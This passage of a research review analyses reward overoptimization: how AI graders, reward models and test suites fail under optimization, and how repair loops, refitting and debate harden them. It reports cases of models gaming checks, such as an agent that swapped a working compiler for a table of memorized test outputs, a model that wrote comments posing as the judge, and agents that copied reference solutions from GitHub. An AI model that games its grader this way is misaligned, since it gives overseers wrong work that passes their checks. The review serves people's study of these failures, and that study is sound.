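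The evidence that quality stalls is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it must fall. A grader that accepts errors at a fixed rate is enough to cap quality, but quality declines only if the grader scores some bad outputs above better ones and the optimizer finds them. Both conditions often hold when reinforcement learning uses a weak reward model, but they may not hold when the grader runs code. In Chuyifei Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites, described in the previous section, the share of rewarded code that was wrong didn't clearly grow even over 800 steps.

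### When the gold standard is also a model

One objection to the founding experiment is that its ground truth was a reward model. The smaller reward models learned only from that model's labels, so the experiment measured how well they imitated it, not how well any of the models predicted what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that any conclusion about deployed systems drawn from the experiment has the same weakness.

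This could bias the result in either direction. The gold standard may have incorrectly scored the strange answers that heavy optimization produces, so part of the measured decline could be scoring error. But Gao and colleagues point out that people's labels may not match what they intend. A system can exploit that mismatch too, and the experiment could not detect it.

Larger models don't remove the objection. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold standard with newer proxies and up to 8,192 answers per prompt, but they mainly studied how the height of the peak depends on the amount of comparison data. They also cite work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

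Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in their stronger judge could not explain their result, because it would shift the whole curve rather than bend it downwards. They are right, but the judge's bias might change as the answers change. If it increasingly penalized a harmless new style, its scores would fall without any loss of quality.

Experiments with an exact gold standard are a better answer to the objection. The decline also appeared when Reddy M and Karmakar ran the programs, when Egashira and colleagues computed the right answers to sums, and when Arunkumar and colleagues checked explanations against every possible case. A faulty gold standard can't explain the decline in those experiments. But they involved small models and narrow tasks, so they confirm that the effect exists without showing how large it is when people judge open-ended work.

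### Stopping before quality falls

Developers can stop optimizing near the peak, before quality collapses, or limit how far the model moves from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that a penalty on divergence worked much like stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

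Stopping early is a good answer to the claim that overoptimization makes automated graders useless. In the example with β = 0.2, a developer who stops at 1,400 samples keeps a gain of 1.25. It is a weaker answer to the third premise, because a developer who stops early accepts that this grader can't improve the system any further.

A developer also needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop, because the grader's score rises both before and after true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best setting for best-of-n needs a sample of true scores. Yang and colleagues could see the peak only because they used a judge that cost about 20 times as much as the one that gave the rewards. They kept this affordable by checking every 20 steps. This also put little optimization pressure on the better judge, since choosing among 30 saved versions of a model is only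 best-of-30.

Warning signs that are easier to measure than true quality may fail. In one version of their training experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar regularly refitted the reward model to a sample of real test results. The model's errors on that sample were almost unrelated to the gap between proxy and true scores, with a rank correlation of 0.06, although the researchers had expected the errors to track the gap.

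Even an accurate average success rate can hide a failure that is getting worse. *CriticHack* (2026) describes how robots trained with a learned visual grader could succeed more often overall while also handling the wrong object more often. A developer who waited for average success to fall would have kept training despite this.

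## How fast a grader must improve

The fourth premise is that graders don't improve fast enough to keep true quality from stalling or falling. Testing this requires a measure of "fast enough". One measure is how much data a reward model needs before optimizing harder against it is worthwhile. Another is how much a grader's approval raises the odds that a piece of work is correct, and whether this changes as the models it grades improve.

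### Data and divergence

The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved for any method, √2 × d, becomes σ√(2K) for a divergence of K, where σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the original model's answers. They also proved a limit for developers who have only M comparisons between answers:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so optimizing harder may help when K is smaller, but only more data can help when the logarithm is smaller.

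The proof uses a simple model with a large pool of possible answers whose true qualities are independent and normally distributed. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Somebody chooses in advance which pairs to compare, without knowing the qualities or the prompt.

The first half of the proof concerns divergence. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity f under the optimized model is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the original model. Let f be t times the amount by which an answer's quality exceeds the average, for any positive t. The original model chooses answers without regard to quality, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, and

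t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t gives a limit on the gain for every t. The lowest of these limits, at t = √(2K)/σ, is σ√(2K).

The second half concerns data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others, so choosing an answer that nobody compared gains nothing on average. At best, a developer can choose the best compared answer that suits the prompt, and on average at most 2pM compared answers suit it. The best of N independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The formula includes an extra 1 because the developer can also settle for an average answer. This limit holds even if the developer knows the exact quality of every compared answer.

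A developer can get within a factor of about √2 of the limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers and choosing the best, which takes no more than M comparisons. The gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, and the logarithm of √(2M) is about half that of M.

Here is what the formula implies if p is 1.

| Comparisons | Largest useful divergence (nats) | Maximum gain, in units of σ |
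|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| 10 million | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| 20 billion | 24.4 | 7.0 |

Going from 100,000 comparisons to 20 billion doubles the useful divergence but raises the maximum gain only 1.4 times.

Whether a grader can improve this fast depends on the optimization method. The divergence of best-of-n is at most about log n − 1, so a developer who doubles the number of samples needs only about twice as many comparisons. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Doubling the steps would then quadruple the divergence, and matching an increase from 12.2 to 48.8 nats would take about 8 × 10²⁰ comparisons. This figure overstates the need, because much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect quality.

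The formula also doesn't predict a decline. If a grader scored each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, average quality would level off once the data ran out.

### Testing the formula

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from their 70-billion-parameter gold standard. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96%.

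The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, which matters a great deal when extrapolating to 20 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell them apart. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80% and 57%. The researchers also fitted a and b to the data, so they tested the shape of the curve but not the predicted size of the gain.

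The theory also differs from the experiment in treating comparisons as useless for judging answers that nobody compared. All the answers to the 128 prompts in the experiment were new, so the proxies must have learned something general about what makes an answer good. A real comparison can therefore be much more useful than the theory allows, or do harm if the reward model generalizes wrongly from it.

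The theory also leaves out comparisons that developers gather later, on the optimized model's outputs. Within the theory, these comparisons would help only a little. A knockout tournament, for example, finds the best of M + 1 answers with M comparisons, which recovers the missing factor of √2. In practice, later comparisons could help much more, because a reward model that learns to reject one exploit may reject similar ones. Aouad and colleagues leave this question to future work, along with tests on human preferences and on models trained by reinforcement learning.

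### Choosing a better reward model

Two reward models trained on the same number of comparisons can differ in quality. Developers usually test reward models on pairs of good and bad answers, counting how often they score the good one higher. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that scores on existing benchmarks of this kind poorly predicted results after optimization.

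They proposed a different measure, the degree of overoptimization, γ. It compares two curves of the gain from best-of-n, one using true quality and the other using the reward model's own score:

γ = area between the two curves / area under the true curve.

A γ of zero means the reward model's score tracks true quality perfectly. For example, if the true gain at distance d is d(1 − 0.2d) and the gain in the reward model's score is d(1 − 0.05d), the areas under these curves up to d = 2.5 are 2.08 and 2.86, so γ is about 0.38.

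Kim and colleagues measured γ for 14 openly available reward models on mathematics problems, where true quality is whether the answer is correct. γ predicted the results of both best-of-n and reinforcement learning well, but measuring it took over 500,000 model runs per reward model. They therefore tried 16 benchmark designs that needed less computation to see which predicted γ best. Here are five of them.

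| Correct answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One, by a person | One, by an early GPT-4 | 3% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by an early GPT-4 | 18% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer, in different styles | 21% |
| Three, by randomly chosen models | Three, by randomly chosen models | 94% |

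The first design resembles the mathematics part of RewardBench, a popular benchmark. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and GPT-4o's versions averaged 407, so a reward model could often tell them apart by length or style without checking the mathematics. The designs that worked best compared answers that came from many models and differed mainly in correctness.

Goodhart's law also applied to the benchmarks. The designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. One design explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ and 74% of the variation in those results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in the results. With only 14 reward models, some of this difference could be chance. Kim and colleagues advise using γ to check a benchmark but not as the goal when designing one.

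Measuring γ also requires a way to measure true quality, and their measurements stop at 1,024 ordinary samples. A reward model could do well on this test and still have a loophole that only longer training would expose. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the model exploited a fine-tuned judge more often than the original judge, even though the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers.

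### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

AI judges are language models, so they may improve along with the models they grade. Test suites improve only when somebody rewrites them. Rajan's newer attacker beat the same tests more than twice as often as the older one did.

The earlier formula for how often accepted work is correct is easier to use here in terms of odds, because the judge then matters only through the ratio of its two pass rates:

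odds that accepted work is correct = odds that an attempt is correct × (pass rate for correct work / pass rate for wrong work).

If a model is right half the time and the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then 90% of accepted answers are correct. The judge is nine times as likely to pass a correct answer as a wrong one, so its approval raises the odds that an answer is correct from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1. If the model's odds of being right increase, the judge's ratio can fall by up to the same factor without making accepted answers less reliable.

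In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both pass rates by having 15 models judge one another's answers to questions with known solutions. As Iyengar found with test suites, wrong answers from stronger models were much harder to catch. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

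If we assume that the judge passes every correct answer, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 3.1 for Llama but by only 1.2 for Qwen3. Accepted answers would then be equally reliable if Llama were right 40% of the time and Qwen3 63%. A stronger model may well improve by that much on the same problems, but developers also give stronger models harder ones. If Qwen3 were right only 40% of the time on those, about 45% of its accepted answers would be correct, compared with 68% of Llama's on the easier problems. This assumes that Qwen3's mistakes are as hard to catch on harder problems as on easier ones. That is plausible because Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that judges caught.

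Better judges helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the answers came from strong models, replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o made little difference. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so these limits may have risen since.

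### Are newer judges better?

The more recent *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models judge 888 proofs that experts had already marked. The same models also wrote proofs for a separate test. The last column is calculated from the two pass rates.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs passed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
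| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 78.9% | 26.7% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 62.1% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 29.4% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 66.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 61.3% | 1.6 |

GPT-5.5 is a better judge than GPT-5.2, since it passes more valid proofs and fewer invalid ones. But a model that is better at writing proofs isn't always better at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 proved nearly three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120b but was no better as a judge. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that were hard to judge, so all these models would probably do better on ordinary ones.

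On 31 problems that appeared in both tests, models that were better at writing proofs also rejected more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They tended to reject more valid proofs too, so some of the apparent improvement is strictness. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all for conventional omissions or other minor points. Strictness was also the main problem in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), where twelve models reviewing hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. It also found that testing the reviewers on artificially inserted bugs made them look safer than they were.

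Judges can improve faster when developers train them specifically to judge. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert-marked proofs and 1,200 repaired ones, and had it accept a proof only if the proof passed all eight separate checks. On 94 new proofs, the ratio of its pass rates rose from 1.6 to 5.3, compared with 3.2 for GPT-5.5. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a modest amount of expert work can improve a judge more than a new generation of general models does.

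These tests compare judges on the same set of proofs, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 catches its own mistakes more reliably than GPT-5.2 catches its own, which is closer to the fourth premise. The best evidence on that comes from an older study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models of five sizes to write summaries and criticize them. Leike cites this study as evidence that AI criticism helps people find flaws. Summaries by larger models were harder to criticize, and the share in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% to over 30%. Yet the larger models were also better at finding flaws in their own summaries, and this ability grew faster than the difficulty of the task.

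This is direct evidence against the fourth premise, but Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. They also didn't know whether it would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models also came no closer to being able to explain all the flaws they could detect.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A judge can't catch a mistake it would make itself. Suppose a model wrongly answers a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, and the judge has a 50% chance of being wrong about it too. If the judge's errors were independent of the model's, it would pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where it erred, and so would accept about 17% of the model's wrong answers. If it picked the same option in 60% of those cases, it would accept 30%.

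The 60% figure is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

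Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. In its simplest form, the measure is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually do so on 91%, the measure is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

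Judges also favoured models similar to themselves. When Qwen2.5-72B judged written answers without an answer key, it marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges showed this preference after controlling for accuracy, though it was generally weaker for larger judges. Goel and colleagues note that this is only a correlation, since nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

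Some of the agreement may have causes other than shared weaknesses. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes as models improve. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, so models can pick the same one by chance.

Still, similar results appear elsewhere. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters reduces the typical error by 8% at a correlation of 0.77 and by 32% at 0.2. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's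 90.5%, though weaker models in the vote probably account for part of that difference.

Checking can help even when the checker shares the mistakes of the model it checks, including when a model checks its own work. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model acting as a checker can focus on one claim, compare several attempts and look up evidence that the attempts missed. However, it may miss a mistake if the attempts don't disagree about it and the checker doesn't examine it.

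### Longer programs and the same number of tests

Longer tasks make grading harder even if the models stay the same. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs from scratch, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The gap between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overestimate the program.

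Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but in the worst tenth of runs, the gap was at least about 27 points larger for each tenfold increase in program size, or about eight points for each doubling. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a rough guide at best.

The benchmark's design explains part of the trend. The shortest group of tasks had an average of 53 visible tests for about 5,000 lines of code, and the longest had 54 for about 46,000. Tests per thousand lines therefore fell from about ten to just over one. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 50 form 1,225.

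Adding visible tests for combined features reduced the gap for a database program from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points for a compiler and made little difference on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that more tests help when an agent can do the work but doesn't know what to fix, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

Agents rarely cheated deliberately. Much more often, they built features that worked separately but not together. Still, one case of cheating shows how selection can make things worse. A search procedure had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then discarded this compiler for a 2,900-line table of memorized outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

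Stronger models had smaller gaps, although none closed the gap. For tasks of a given length, the same tests are therefore more trustworthy when the model is better, but they become less trustworthy as tasks get longer. Whether the gap grows over time depends on whether developers lengthen tasks faster than models improve and whether they write more tests to match.

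## Strengthening graders by repair, retraining and debate

Developers can also try to improve a grader, and they increasingly use AI models to do it. One model can search for wrong solutions that pass while another rewrites the tests to reject them. Developers can also retrain a reward model on the answers it wrongly scored highly, or have a critic argue against the optimized model before an AI judge. How much these methods weaken the fourth premise depends on what new information they give the grader.

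### Attacking and repairing tests in a loop

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with three roles. A hacker model tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round and can read the record of its earlier failures. If it succeeds, a fixer model studies the attack and edits a copy of the tests to reject it. A solver model then attempts the task honestly. If the solver passes, the new tests replace the old ones. If it doesn't, the old tests stay and the fixer sees what went wrong. The loop ends when the hacker fails all three attempts in a round, or after ten rounds.

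The solver is there because a fixer could stop every attack by rejecting everything. Something similar happened by accident on KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast programs for graphics processors. To save computation, Zhong and colleagues checked the repairs against one stored reference solution instead of a solver model. The reference didn't use the standard submission method shown in the instructions, so the check missed repairs that blocked it. The table gives the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's submissions that passed.

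| Version of the tests | Attacks based on published exploits | Other attacks | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After relaxing two of the repairs | 0% | 0% | 98% |

To get the last row, the researchers had to show the fixer some honest solutions that the tests had rejected. The zeros for attacks are also less impressive than they look, because the attacker could not adapt. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and ran the same ones against every version.

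Repairs take little work when many tasks share a grader. All 100 KernelBench tasks use the same one, and the fixers could copy each other's work. The final tests for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none of its own.

On Terminal-Bench, where each task has its own tests, the results were more modest. A solver model checked every repair this time. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, but the pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, the new tests rejected honest solutions that changed the quantity the model minimizes, though such a change is often reasonable.

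This kind of repair can't fix some tasks. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, this leaves the same visible result as deleting the file. More rounds of the loop can't help, because no test can access the information needed to distinguish overwriting from deletion.

### How attack success fell from 69.9% to 12.1%

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, improved the loop by moving the tests into a separate sandbox and copying in only the agent's expected output files, so that an agent can't tamper with the tests directly. They also made it harder for a bad repair to get through. A model reviews each change to see whether it weakens or alters the task, the new tests have to accept every stored honest solution, and a solver that has seen neither the tests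 nor a reference solution still has to pass.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, ran the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Stronger models then attacked the results. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded. In the last column, the attacker could read the tests.

| Version of the tests | Honest attempts | Attacks without seeing the tests | Attacks after reading the tests |
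|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The headline figure fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, with little harm to honest work. About 40 of those 58 percentage points came from the separate sandbox, before the loop had found any flaws. The first two rounds of repair contributed another 12 points, and the last ten rounds only one.

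The remaining successes were concentrated in a few tasks. After 15 rounds, Opus 5 got past the tests at least once in three attempts on 17.6% of the tasks. Its overall success rate was 12.1%, so it succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on those tasks. Most tasks had therefore become fairly secure against this attacker, but the rest were still easy to exploit.

Whether 12.1% or 63.1% is the better guide depends on what the optimized model can learn about its grader. Zhong and colleagues point out that agents normally see only the task, which supports using the lower figure. But an agent in training gets a score after each of thousands of attempts, and can learn a good deal about the tests without reading them. The higher figure shows that many loopholes remained. Zeng and colleagues leave training a model on the repaired tasks to future work, so neither figure measures how much a model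 would exploit those tasks in training.

Part of the improvement came from making repairs repeatedly. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 successful attacks and then made a single repair, with the same kind of checks, an attacker who could read the tests still succeeded 83.3% of the time. Each repair seems to expose weaknesses that were not worth attacking before. Letting the hacker read the tests during the loop mattered even more. Without access to them, the weaker model missed so many flaws that Opus 5 succeeded 91.2% of the time after reading the tests. Removing all the checks on repairs lowered that rate to 57.5%, but then only 71.2% of honest attempts passed.

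Results on other collections varied. On 155 automatically generated command-line tasks from the SETA collection, Opus 5's success rate without seeing the tests fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. On 53 KernelBench tasks it fell from 93.1% to zero, but it was still 81.1% when Opus 5 could read the tests. The 81.1% rate is a correction to the zeros in the earlier KernelBench experiment, although the two experiments used different repairs.

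The method has two limits that matter for the fourth premise. First, the loop needs honest solutions. Zeng and colleagues included only tasks that Luna could already solve, and Zhong and colleagues dropped 23 of their original 100 tasks because the solver failed. The attackers were stronger than the model that made the repairs, but the weaker model could solve the tasks. On harder tasks, someone else would have to supply the honest solutions, and as KernelBench showed, a single one may not be enough.

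The other limit is that the loop can miss wrong work that looks honest. An AI judge classifies each passing solution as an attack or a legitimate success, both inside the loop and in the final evaluation. If it labels a wrong solution legitimate, the loop doesn't report the solution to the fixer, and the evaluation doesn't count it as a successful attack. The loop should therefore be better at stopping blatant cheating than at stopping the subtly wrong fixes that make up most of the accepted errors in ordinary software benchmarks.

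### What repair costs when people do it

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more labour-intensive repair. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the 731 tasks of the original SWE-Bench Pro. The project repaired 391 tasks and retired 89, which is about 50 minutes of engineers' time for each task repaired or retired. AI-assisted audits had flagged 200 tasks, and an engineer checked every flag. The main thing the engineers added was an independent reading of the instructions. When one engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second had to solve the task from the new text alone, without having seen the original or the reference patch.

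| Main defect | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Most of these defects made the benchmark reject correct work. Tests that check too little are the clearest cause of accepted errors, and the engineers retired 33 of the 34 tasks with such tests because they weren't writing new ones. This probably helps explain why Rajan could still get wrong patches past the tests on 23 of 100 repaired tasks. For each of the 23, Rajan has since produced an extra test that rejects the wrong patch and accepts the reference.

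Human repair of Terminal-Bench also missed cases where the grader passed wrong solutions. According to Rajan, the maintainers fixed problems in about 30% of the tasks in version 2.1, but didn't fix any of the four wrong passes Rajan had found on the version 2 leaderboard.

Purely automated repair costs far less, but developers can't yet trust it without checks. Rajan ran four versions of a repair loop on 11 tasks, eight of which were hackable, for between two and six dollars each. None fully repaired more than two of the eight, partly because most of the AI-written tests also rejected the reference patch. But a good test can be useful beyond the patch it was written for. On DeepSWE, tests that Rajan obtained for 12 wrong patches rejected 31 of 437 passing patches to the same tasks, including the original 12. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, so some of them may be correct.

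Restricting what the agent can access may help more for the same effort than improving the tests. Before engineers cut off internet access for SWE-Bench Pro, one leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks.

Repair also takes time. When the repaired version appeared in October 2026, eight months after OpenAI had recommended the original benchmark, Claude Opus 5 could already solve 99.4% of it. The repair made the scores more accurate, but the benchmark could no longer distinguish between the best models.

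OpenAI notes that better models also make flaws in an evaluation easier to find, because they can inspect the tests and the agents' work in much more depth. Dan and colleagues had strong agents attempt the tasks, examined the failures, and found problems in 39 tasks that an audit of the instructions, tests and reference patches had missed. The ability to find a grader's errors therefore improves along with the ability to exploit them. The slow part is deciding what the grader should have accepted, which people still had to do in this project.

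### Refitting a reward model

Developers correct a reward model by collecting new comparisons, since it has no tests to rewrite. They usually work in rounds, first optimizing a model against the current reward model for a while, then sampling the model's new answers. People, or a grader that the developers trust more, compare these answers in pairs. The developers then retrain the reward model on both the old and new comparisons and resume optimizing.

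New comparisons are valuable because they involve answers that were rare when the developers collected the old ones. Suppose a reward model gives padded answers two points too many relative to how it scores plain ones, or more simply, scores padding two points above plain writing when people dislike it. If a share s of the answers are padded, then a random pair contains one padded and one plain answer with probability

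2s(1 − s).

Only these pairs show what people think of padding. If the original model pads one answer in 10,000, a set of 1,000 pairs will probably contain no padded answers. If the optimized model pads half its answers, the same number of pairs will contain about 500.

Suppose people prefer the padded answer in 27% of those 500 pairs. With a two-point lead for padding, the old reward model would have predicted 88%. A new fit to these pairs changes the difference in score until the prediction matches the choices, which happens at

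log(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1.

The score for padding falls from two points above plain writing to one point below it, with a standard error of about 0.1. A few hundred comparisons can therefore close a loophole that a far larger set from the original model would have missed, so later comparisons may be worth more than the data law in the previous section allows.

If developers wait until every answer is padded, s in the formula is 1, and comparing the new answers with each other reveals nothing about padding. They then have to compare the new answers with answers from an earlier version of the model.

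Refitting won't correct the reward model's error if the people who compare the answers also prefer padded ones, because their new labels will confirm it. New labels can also reflect a loophole only after the optimized model has started to use it. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one loophole, their model soon exploited another. If that pattern held for a reward model, a long run could need dozens of rounds of labelling, unless each new fit also closed loopholes that nobody had labelled yet.

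One round of good labels can help, as it did for Kong and colleagues' judge of mathematical proofs, though they tested the judge only on a fixed set of proofs. A grader that developers refit during training may fit the newest data well and still be unsafe to optimize against. In Reddy M and Karmakar's experiment, how well the grader fit that data was almost no guide to how far its scores had drifted from the truth.

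*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a kind of repeated correction that uses fewer resources. One model rewrites an AI judge's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. The judge rated software projects from 1 to 5, and the process aimed to match a set of reference ratings. Over six rounds, improvements from rewriting the rubric levelled off. The only reliable gain came from constraining the order in which the judge wrote its output.

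An early version of Wahi's system also showed how correcting a grader can go wrong. The optimizing model replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose that the software couldn't read, so the software filled in a default rating of 3 each time. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric. Agreement with the reference ratings had become a target, and the system improved it with ratings that involved no judgment. This evidence comes from one company's experience with small test sets, and a model calibrated against engineers had produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings. Still, the example shows that a process for improving graders needs its own protection against Goodhart's law.

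Developers can also combine several reward models or judges and use the average score. This ensemble helps with errors that the members don't share. If all errors are the same size and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging k members multiplies the typical error by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

At a correlation of 0.77, the figure given earlier for forecasts by three leading models, even an ensemble with unlimited members would reduce the typical error by only 12%. The remaining errors are shared by all the members, and optimization selects for them.

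### Training against a critic

Debate changes what the judge reads without changing the judge itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play two parts. As "Alice" it solves a mathematics problem, and as "Bob" it criticizes Alice's solution. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes for Alice, and Bob's is the remaining share, so if Alice gets six votes, the rewards are 0.75 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob.

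The reasoning is that a model good enough to fool the judge may also be good enough to expose the trick. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. Bob is meant to prevent it by improving along with Alice. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob doesn't have to be honest as long as he makes Alice's answers better.

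The judge stayed frozen throughout and could solve about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The trained model, from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure results, except in one comparison run where they trained directly on it.

To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. The coefficient is

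(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If three-quarters of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts 95% of answers regardless of quality is right 72.5% of the time, but its coefficient is 0.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's coefficient declined steadily. Alice learned to write comments as if she were the judge or another participant, and did so in about 90% of her answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

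With Bob, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

Kenton and colleagues consider the two-point gain less important than the fact that accuracy then stayed near its peak under debate, whereas it declined without Bob. For developers who have no answer key, a method that keeps quality steady removes much of the danger of training for too long.

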